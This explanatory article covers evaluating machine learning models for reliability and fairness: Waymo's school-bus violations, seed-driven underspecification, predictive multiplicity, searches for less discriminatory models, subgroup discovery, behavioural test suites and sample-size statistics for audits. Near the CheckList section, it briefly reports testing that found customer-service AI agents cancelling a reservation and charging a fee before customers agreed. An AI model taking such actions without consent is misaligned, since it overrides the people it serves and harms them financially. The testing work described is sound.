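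According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, the company also said that its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that it knew of no injuries. The claim about human drivers may be true, since people illegally pass school buses too. Checking it would require the number of stopped buses the cars met and the rate at which human drivers pass them, and the count of 24 violations includes neither. Waymo also pointed out that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents the DMV cited.

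On average, replacing typical human drivers with Waymo's cars appears to greatly reduce injuries on the city streets where the company already operates, and the school bus violations do not come close to outweighing the 841 avoided crashes. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that waiting for nearly perfect cars would allow more harm than introducing imperfect ones that are somewhat safer than people. This supports keeping the cars on the road while fixing the faults, but it is a weak reason to refuse a narrow restriction, such as avoiding a school district's streets at certain hours, which would give up only a small part of the benefit.

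Waymo writes that the crash figures are not meant to show whether its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before each software release, using separate tests and a written argument called a safety case. The figures also combine many versions of the software, and the cars have not yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes alone.

The crash figures are even less informative about places with different conditions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, but the crash comparison covers five. None of the five gets much snow, so neither the human figures nor Waymo's include much driving in it. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing to start driverless operations in Denver, where snow is common.

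To get California's freeway ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to specific situations, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. These conditions address the problem better than another overall crash rate would.

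## Can two models with the same score treat people differently?

A team that trains a model twice on the same data usually gets two different models, because training starts from random internal numbers and takes the examples in random order. A setting called the random seed controls both. The two models can have the same score on the development set and still differ in how well they serve a subgroup or handle an unfamiliar situation. If the team compares them only by that score, which one reaches users is a matter of chance.

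D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

One of their illustrations is an epidemic forecast. In the first weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the early case counts, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But an infected person infects 3 others in the first case and 1.4 in the second. At the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first forecast and 4.5% in the second. More case counts from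 those early weeks would not help to choose between the two forecasts.

When a task is underspecified, some of the models with equally good scores may avoid a fault that others have. The marking on one hospital's X-rays is a different problem. If a misleading pattern like that raises the score, training tends to produce models that rely on it, and retraining with a new seed won't help. OODSelect found weaknesses that many models shared, while D'Amour and colleagues looked for weaknesses that vary from one training run to the next.

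### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of each model, usually changing only the random seed. They compared the versions on ordinary test data and on "stress tests", which use a subgroup, unfamiliar data or deliberately altered inputs.

One of the models detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The researchers made ten versions that differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. AUC varied little between versions on 3,712 ordinary test images, but more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Smaller test sets produce more variation, but even after accounting for this, the researchers calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

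They also trained ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions, using the same procedure each time. Some versions had larger accuracy gaps between skin types than others. This evidence is weaker because the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests is not very surprising.

A third experiment used 1,000 simple models that predict eye pressure from genes, trained mostly on data from British people. The models' ranking on other British people had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people of other backgrounds, so the British test was almost no help in choosing a model for everyone else.

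For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a model Google released in 2018. They trained five copies from scratch on the same text, then trained each copy 20 times for each task, which gave 100 versions per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and another was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. To test for stereotypes on the first task, they checked whether a version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many jobs and correlated the results with the share of U.S. workers in each job who are women.

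| Task | Score on the ordinary test | Correlation with women's share of each job |
|---|---|---|
| Rating sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Resolving pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% | 0.26 to 0.51 |

More accurate versions were not much more likely to rely on stereotypes. A team could therefore have chosen a less stereotyped version with little or no loss of accuracy, but only if it had measured stereotyping.

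Newer models can vary in the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six random seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. On a collection that recorded speakers' ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between versions, while the usual margin of error, calculated from a single version, was only 1.76 points wide.

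More training data reduced the seed's effect. With 460 hours, the seed caused more variation than a major design choice (how finely the model divides up the audio) on 23 of 30 fairness comparisons, but with 960 hours of more varied recordings, it did so on only 6. An 8-billion-parameter model still varied by 2.66 points on Common Voice, although Ginjala and colleagues trained only three versions of it. Larger models may also vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained with different seeds came back into agreement faster late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones.

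A subgroup test of one version therefore provides little evidence about the next version, even if the company retrains the model in exactly the same way. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging studies to show that variation between seeds also raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

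### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are about equally accurate give the same person different answers. In an example adapted from theirs, four models predict which of 100 loan applicants will repay. The applicants fall into four sets of 25.

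| Applicants | Would repay? | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Next 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Next 25 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Last 25 | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Bold type marks the mistakes. Each model is wrong about a different 25 people, so any two models disagree about 50 people. Every applicant's answer depends on which model the lender picks.

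The choice of model can also affect whole groups. Suppose the second set of applicants are all women and the third are all men. Models 2 and 3 are equally accurate and each approve 25 people, but Model 2 approves only women and Model 3 approves only men.

The more accurate two models are, the fewer people they can disagree about. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is 50% for two models with 75% accuracy and 2% for two with 99% accuracy.

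Marx and colleagues measured the disagreement on data about offenders assessed with COMPAS. They found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one that gave more than 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the models that disagreed most. Two models that a team happened to train would probably agree more often.

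Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement when they studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. With data on 17,542 releases, they built many models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. These models agreed about individuals much more often than the theoretical minimum. Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. This protects inmates from an unlucky choice of model, but it can increase, and never reduce, the number of future reoffenders whom the tool classes as low risk.

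Counting yes-or-no disagreements can also miss differences in risk scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two models make identical yes-or-no predictions, but one puts a case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. This matters if the score itself affects the decision, for example if a lender uses it to set an interest rate.

### Choosing the fairer model

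If equally accurate models treat groups differently, a developer can choose the one with the smallest gap, as a few lenders already do. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that US law should require companies to look for such a model before using one in lending, hiring or housing. They reason that errors can be distributed among people in many ways at any error rate above the lowest achievable one, and that a company is unlikely to have found the fairest way by accident. Developers already try many inputs and settings to improve accuracy, so they could also compare the gap between groups, usually measured as the difference in selection rates, such as the share of applicants approved.

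Some results support the argument. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) reports the models with the smallest and largest gaps among those that predict about as well as COMPAS. Both kinds matched COMPAS on test data, and some did better. Singh and Castillo's models for Catalonia were more accurate than the existing tool and had smaller gaps in error rates, although part of the improvement may come from 17 times as much training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained a model to predict kidney injury and left out the time of day, which may reflect hospital routine more than a patient's health. It did as well on the ordinary test as a model that included the time of day.

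If the groups differ in the outcome, choosing a fairer model must eventually reduce accuracy. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans, and 60% of one and 50% of the other would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those applicants. Making the approval rates equal would require wrong decisions for a tenth of one group, or 5% of all applicants. Equalizing the rates therefore has to reduce accuracy only if the model is already more than 95% accurate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It concludes that the limit rarely matters in practice, but cautions that a fairer rule can exist that no training method can find.

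To see what a simple search could achieve, researchers retrained models thousands of times, using random samples of the training data or new seeds. From each batch of 100, they kept the model with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on one set of held-out data, then tested that model on another set. On the Adult data set, which is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, this narrowed the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, with no statistically significant loss of performance. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap narrowed by about one point or less, and performance improved slightly. For logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap narrowed by 1.7 points, but performance fell a little.

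These are modest gains for a method that requires no new ideas or data. However, they are measured against the average of the 100 models, so a team that normally keeps the best performer would give up somewhat more performance. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests a wider search in mortgage lending, comparing different types of model as well as versions of the same one.

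### How far to search, and what to believe

A company can limit its search for a fairer model, although companies object that the search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the fairest possible model can be computationally intractable, but that a company with full information could efficiently get very close. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop. The company decides in advance what training one more model costs and what a smaller gap is worth. After each model, the method calculates an upper limit on the improvement to expect from another, and the company stops when that improvement is no longer worth the cost. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than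 ten. Cost is therefore a weak objection for the small models common in lending, though it would be a stronger objection to training 60 versions of a large language model.

Chance is a bigger problem when groups are small. Suppose 100 models would each approve half of a group's applicants in the long run. If a company tests them on 50 people from the group and the models' results are independent, the luckiest model will approve about 34 people, or 68%, and look much fairer than it is. Real candidate models resemble one another, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

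Limited data made the search by Laufer and colleagues less reliable. On a much smaller credit data set from Germany, where the gap was tiny to begin with, the search produced no significant improvement. The model that looked fairest of the 100 on the first held-out set was also the fairest on the second less than 2% of the time, hardly better than picking one at random. Even on the Adult data, the same model was fairest on both sets only 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the method. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing the company for that.

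A company can also fit its model to pass the audit. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid and every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, but it is useless. A very flexible model can do something similar less visibly. Laufer and colleagues argue that courts must look beyond measured results and ask whether a model is likely to work on new people. For companies, Black and colleagues recommend testing fairness as rigorously as accuracy, for instance on extra held-out data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) also cites an analysis in which different design and evaluation choices gave a single model very different fairness scores.

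Even when a search finds models with smaller gaps between groups, people may disagree about whether they perform as well as the original. Upstart, a US lender that uses machine learning, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than non-Hispanic white applicants. It then tried different combinations of inputs and settings, and found several models with smaller gaps whose performance was within the margin of error of Upstart's model. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The work had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model in the meantime.

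The monitor's standard was reasonable, since a company can hardly call a difference essential if it cannot measure that difference reliably. But a model whose score is lower by less than the margin of error may still be slightly worse, and a small loss on each loan can add up for a large lender. Upstart would have had a stronger objection if it had shown how much money the difference was likely to cost.

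### Making a model smaller or more private

Engineers often modify a finished model so that it needs less memory and computation to run. They may prune it by removing internal connections, or quantize it by storing its numbers with less precision. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) observes that teams usually limit how much performance a compressed model may lose, but that developers of pruning methods seldom check the effect on fairness. Limiting the drop in overall performance does little to protect small groups, because they barely affect the average.

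*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) measured how pruning affects a model that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs. The full model was 94.7% accurate. Removing 95% of its connections raised its error rate by about a quarter, lowering accuracy to roughly 93.4%. The table shows how often the model wrongly reported blond hair, averaged over ten training runs.

| | Full model | Pruned model | Relative increase |
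|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.73% | 3.08% | 13% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Older men | 1.12% | 2.26% | 102% |

After pruning, the false positive rate for older men doubled, while the overall rate rose by about a third of a percentage point. Whether pruning made the model less fair to men depends on the comparison. Men still had a much lower false positive rate than women, and the gap narrowed slightly, from 3.2 to 3.0 percentage points.

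*Prune Responsibly* found more generally that accuracy fell most on classes that were rare in the training data or hard to recognise. Later, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) tested models with 80% to 99.5% of their connections removed and developed criteria for spotting the images most at risk of biased predictions. Engineers can use these criteria to reduce the bias substantially.

Quantization can affect some languages more than others. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested four language models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. Performance fell most in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, though quantization occasionally improved results. Automatic tests also understated the harm. In Japanese, automatic scores fell by an average of 1.7%, while human evaluators reported a drop of 16.0% on realistic requests. A team that relied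 on the automatic scores could easily have considered the quantized model good enough.

Some quantization methods use a sample text, often in English, to decide which of a model's numbers to store more precisely. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that using an English sample did not disproportionately harm performance in other languages.

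Privacy protection can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. The usual method caps the influence of each example on each training step and then adds random noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that accuracy fell much more for groups with few examples. A model trained this way to identify people's sex from photographs was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than without the privacy protection.

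The cap helps explain why. Examples from a rare group often have a large influence, because the model is still getting them wrong. Suppose 950 common examples each have an influence of 0.8 and 50 rare ones each have an influence of 4. The rare group then supplies 200 of the total 960, or 21%. With a cap of 1, it supplies 50 of 810, or 6%. The added noise also makes this weaker signal harder to learn from. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a modified training method to prevent this unequal loss of accuracy.

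## How is a weak group found, and how sure can one be?

Groups are easiest to check when the team has already recorded what defines them, such as patients' sex and age or the scanner that took an image. The team still has to choose which measure to compare. *KAISEN* gives the example of a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Delayed treatment can kill, so the most important comparison is the share of cases the model misses in each group. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, false alarms matter too, because they can lead doctors to discuss end-of-life care with a family too early.

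Attributes tend to occur together, so a gap that appears to come from one may come from another. In their mammography study, Woo and colleagues found that architectural distortion still raised the risk of a missed abnormality after they accounted for breast density, race and age, while neither density nor race had a significant association with misses.

To find a weak group that nobody has recorded, a team has to add labels, study the model's errors or let a program search for patterns.

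### Labels, error reviews and clusters

Schema completion is one of the methods Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe. An expert lists the subsets that might matter and labels them in the test data, and the team then computes results for each one. Only the test set needs the extra labels, which is much less work than relabelling the training data. A professional body could also draw up a standard list for all developers to use. Schema completion showed that the hip fracture model was weak on cervical and subtle fractures. But the method tests only the subsets the expert thinks to list, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

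In error auditing, an auditor looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did when he noticed the missing chest drains. This takes less labelling, and the auditor does not have to guess the groups in advance. But a pattern among the errors still has to be checked. Most missed cases might lack a drain because most cases do, so the radiologist had to label the other test images too before he could compare the rates. The method also depends on what the auditor happens to notice, and a rare group may produce too few errors for anyone to see a pattern.

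To automate the search, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard method that sorts cases into a chosen number of clusters by similarity. They applied it to the numbers the network computes just before it gives its answer, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster, which would have been a strong hint to anyone who looked at both sets of images. On the MURA bone X-rays, however, the clusters were almost no help, because degenerative joint disease appeared in 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

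### Automatic discovery

Later "slice discovery" programs refine the same idea. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers. The program usually shortens the list, groups images with similar lists, and ranks the groups by how well the model does on them. It needs only one trained model, whereas OODSelect needs hundreds.

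Olesen and colleagues used this method to find a new shortcut in models that detect atelectasis. They labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst groups, with and without atelectasis. Heart monitor cables appeared in 95% of the images without atelectasis in the worst group and 10% of those in the best group. Among images with atelectasis, cables appeared in 50% of those in the worst group and 99% of those in the best group. The models did badly on images that showed cables without atelectasis or atelectasis without cables, so they had probably learned to associate the two.

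Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, compared automatic discovery of groups with the usual breakdown by recorded attributes. They adapted Domino, an existing program that groups images by appearance and by the tested model's predictions. They first checked it on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. The program had no information about either mark, but it found groups on which the model's accuracy matched its accuracy on images with and without the tag.

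They then used the program on unaltered X-rays, sorting them into 15 groups to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in the worst. None of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other illnesses, revealed a group that weak. The discovered groups didn't correspond to those attributes, so a hospital would still have to work out what the badly served patients had in common.

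On pictures of skin lesions, the program found a group of 738 images on which the model was only 5% accurate. Of these, 721 showed benign lesions, so the model must have wrongly called about 95% of those malignant. This is less alarming than it sounds, because these errors affect roughly 1% of the benign lesions in the test set, and a program that groups images partly by the model's predictions will naturally put such false alarms together. The group is useful if its images share something a doctor could recognise beforehand. There is some sign that they do, since the discovered groups aligned well with lesion size and colour.

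Slice discovery can miss faults tied to details that the network's list of numbers leaves out, such as subtle differences in how a machine produced the image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays by their frequencies instead. A Fourier transform breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies, from coarse (broad areas of light and dark) to fine (sharp edges and grain). The researchers measured the average strength of the patterns at each frequency in each image, then clustered images whose profiles had a similar shape.

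Models trained on X-rays from one collection were tested on three others. AUC varied more between the clusters of images than between random clusters with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and sick patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. In one collection, a model that detects fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645 on its worst cluster. Grouping the same images by age, sex and the direction of the X-ray gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863.

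The worst of several clusters tends to look worse than it is, partly because chance affects which cluster scores lowest. The model did worse on images with unusual profiles than on the full test set in seven of nine combinations of disease and collection, but better in the other two. Halimi and colleagues could not explain the differences by looking at the images or at patients' demographics. A hospital could use the method to flag images on which the model may be unreliable, but the method gives developers little idea of what to fix.

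### From a group to an explanation

Most of these programs return a set of images, and a person has to decide what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought caused the failures. The researchers then collected other pictures fitting each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

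Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. Descriptions were correct for 73% of groups from Domino, 49% of groups from another program, PlaneSpot, and 35% of random collections of errors. Only Domino was significantly better than the random collections. All three students who saw a group gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

A description that fitted the pictures well was no more likely to be correct. Suppose a model detects 90% of stop signs in snow and 90% elsewhere. If the test set has 200 snowy signs, the model misses 20, and a program that looks for similar errors may group those 20 together. Anyone who sees the group may conclude that snow is the problem. The team can avoid this mistake by testing the model on new snowy pictures, chosen without regard to whether the model gets them wrong.

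*GH-ESD* (2025) builds a different check into the search. It scores how closely each case fits a proposed description and keeps the description only if errors become steadily more common as the fit improves.

### Written tests for named situations

When a team already has a situation in mind, it can write test cases instead of looking for them in its data. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList for doing this with language software. The team lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and writes up to three types of test for each:

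- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as a complaint.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its score more positive.

Templates turn one idea into hundreds of test cases by filling in different words. Invariance and directional tests can be run without knowing the correct answers, because they only compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the input.

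Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The products failed 90% to 100% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". An ordinary test set can hide this kind of weakness. Two research models were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences in such a set that contained a negation, but they failed most of the tests written with a negated neutral statement, such as "This aircraft is not private".

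The method also helped Microsoft's own team, which already tested carefully, find many faults it had not known about in a five-hour session. In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing another model. Those with CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant faults, while those without them found 2.2.

These products are now old, but the approach also works for language models that carry out tasks. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that generates tests for customer service agents, including tests of the limits on what an agent is allowed to do. One airline agent cancelled a reservation before the customer confirmed, and a telecom agent charged $4.00 for extra data before the customer agreed to the price. Long, varied answers are harder to mark. *Acceptance-Test-Driven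 Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends combining automatic checks with human review and repeated runs, because a language model that marks answers has its own biases, such as preferring longer answers.

Written tests suit rare situations like the stopped school bus, since the tester can create as many cases as needed. They miss faults that nobody thinks to test for, and they do not show how often a fault occurs in use, because the cases are not a sample of what users send. Passing them proves little about fairness. The commercial products correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this only means the products were not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.

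### How many cases a test needs

A measured accuracy is an estimate, and it becomes less certain as the group gets smaller. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy a measured on n cases is

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

With 100 cases and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

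Comparing two groups takes more data, because both figures are uncertain. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning such a comparison. If the two groups are the same size and have true accuracies a₁ and a₂, then

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For accuracies of 90% and 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group. The last column of the table gives the random sample size needed to include that many members of a group that makes up 2% of the population.

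| True accuracies | Cases per group | Random sample if the group is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 3,000 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 34,000 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 | 190,000 |
| 90% and 89% | 15,000 | 740,000 |

The sample sizes in the last column are somewhat larger than necessary, because a random sample of 34,000 would also contain more than 33,000 people from outside the group, enough to measure the model's accuracy on them almost exactly. Singh and colleagues' formula for groups of different sizes shows that about 400 members of the small group, and so a random sample of about 20,000, would be enough to tell 90% accuracy from 85%. A team that deliberately collected cases from each group would need only about 1,360, with 680 from each. Kale and Bajwa did something similar when they balanced their X-rays by sex, age and finding.

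Measuring recall takes still more data, because only positive cases count towards it. If 5% of patients have a disease, finding 680 with it in each group means testing about 13,600 people per group. In a test of an income prediction model, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases to compare recall as to compare the rate of positive predictions.

Medical data sets often fall far short of this. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes 20,413 patients in a study of kidney injury, of whom 508 were Asian. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum for building a model on these data according to a standard calculation, would include about 13 Asian patients. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* reports results on 97 patients for a model that predicts who will not respond to a drug. It was 100% accurate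 for patients aged 40 or over, but there were only four. Among the 21 patients with the most active disease, it was 95% accurate but had a recall of zero, because it missed the only patient who did not respond. The paper rightly draws no conclusions about fairness from these figures.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a lender's model rejects half of all applicants, and one group has four members. Even if the model rejects all four, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

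*Model-based metrics* (2021) uses a statistical model to estimate all the groups' results together, so the estimate for a small group draws on data from the others. This reduces the uncertainty, but it works best when similar groups get similar results. If a small group is an exception, its estimate may be pulled towards the rest, and the problem may look milder than it is.

### When a test finds no failures

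A system that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A driverless car that passes 300 tests with a stopped school bus could still fail about once in every 100 encounters. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Repeating the same test on a quiet street adds little, because the trials have to be independent and resemble the situations the car will meet.

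### Searching many groups

The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or regions. These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups before age is included. A test set of 34,000 cases would average 13 per group.

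Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a model works equally well for everyone and a team tests 100 groups at the 5% level, the team should expect about five to look significantly worse or better by chance. With 2,592 groups, it should expect about 130. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 groups, the threshold for each is 0.05%, and telling 90% from 85% takes about 1,600 cases per group instead of 680. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It allows some false alarms but aims to keep their average share of the reported findings below a limit, such as 10%. The team ranks its results from the lowest p-value to the highest, and the threshold gets looser further down the list. With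 100 tests and a 10% limit, the strongest result would need a p-value of 0.1% or less to be reported alone, but the team could report the ten strongest together if the tenth had a p-value of 1% or less.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, repeatedly resample the test data to see how much the gaps in many groups vary by chance. They use this to calculate limits on the gaps that hold for all the groups at once. An auditor can then flag groups where the model clearly does badly and certify others where it does well enough.

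Another protection is to look for weak groups in one part of the data and check them in another. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. They listed properties of the questions, such as length, then shuffled each property's values at random among the questions to see how large a difference in error rates chance could produce. When the actual difference for a property exceeded this level in the first half of the data, they checked whether it was also at least ten points in the second half.

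In a test that Repantis and colleagues designed, their method confirmed that the model made far more errors when a question took several lookups (65% against 7.5%). On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search program found groups with high error rates, but their method confirmed no patterns. It could have missed real ones, because in their simulations it confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time with samples this small. It was also no better than standard corrections for multiple testing, and one of these, Benjamini–Hochberg, gave fewer false alarms when combined with the same second check.

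When there is too little data to tell whether a model meets a standard for some group, the decision depends on the team's starting assumption. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist", who accepts a model unless the evidence shows that it falls below the standard for some group, with a "pessimist", who rejects it unless the evidence shows that it meets the standard for every group. Suppose the standard is 85% accuracy, and the model scores 88% on a group of 100 people. With the margin of error that Himmelreich and colleagues use, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 93%, so the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist rejects it. If the group had 1,000 people and the same 88% score, both would accept it.

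The optimist's rule is most lenient for the groups with the least data, and would accept 75% accuracy in a group of 20. The pessimist's rule gives a developer a reason to collect more data on small groups, but almost no model could pass it with thousands of groups. The pessimist's rule makes most sense where mistakes are dangerous and the team can limit the list to a few groups chosen in advance.

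### What a gap means

Even a gap that is certainly real does not prove that the model is unfair, because the best possible model will generally perform differently in groups with different kinds of cases (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

Suppose a model predicts kidney disease from blood pressure alone. In this invented example, two groups differ only in that more people in the second have high blood pressure, because of worse living conditions. In both groups, 5% of people with normal blood pressure and 70% of those with high blood pressure have the disease. The most accurate model predicts disease for everyone with high blood pressure and no one else.

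| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Recall | 78% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 32% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |

The model has lower accuracy for the second group, lower recall for the first, and equal precision for both, so which group it seems to serve worse depends on the measure. Yet it gives two people with the same blood pressure the same answer, whichever group they belong to, and no model with only this information could be more accurate for either group. To equalize accuracy, a team would have to make the model worse for the first group or find a more informative measurement for the second.

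Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted evaluation to the usual breakdown. If the two groups are the same size, 40% of the whole population has high blood pressure, and the model's overall accuracy is 85%. The team reweights the population so that 60% have high blood pressure, as in the second group. The model is 95% accurate for people without high blood pressure and 70% accurate for people with it, so its reweighted accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%. This matches its accuracy in the second group, so the difference in blood pressure rates explains the gap. If the reweighted figure had been 86%, the team would have to look for another cause of the remaining six points.

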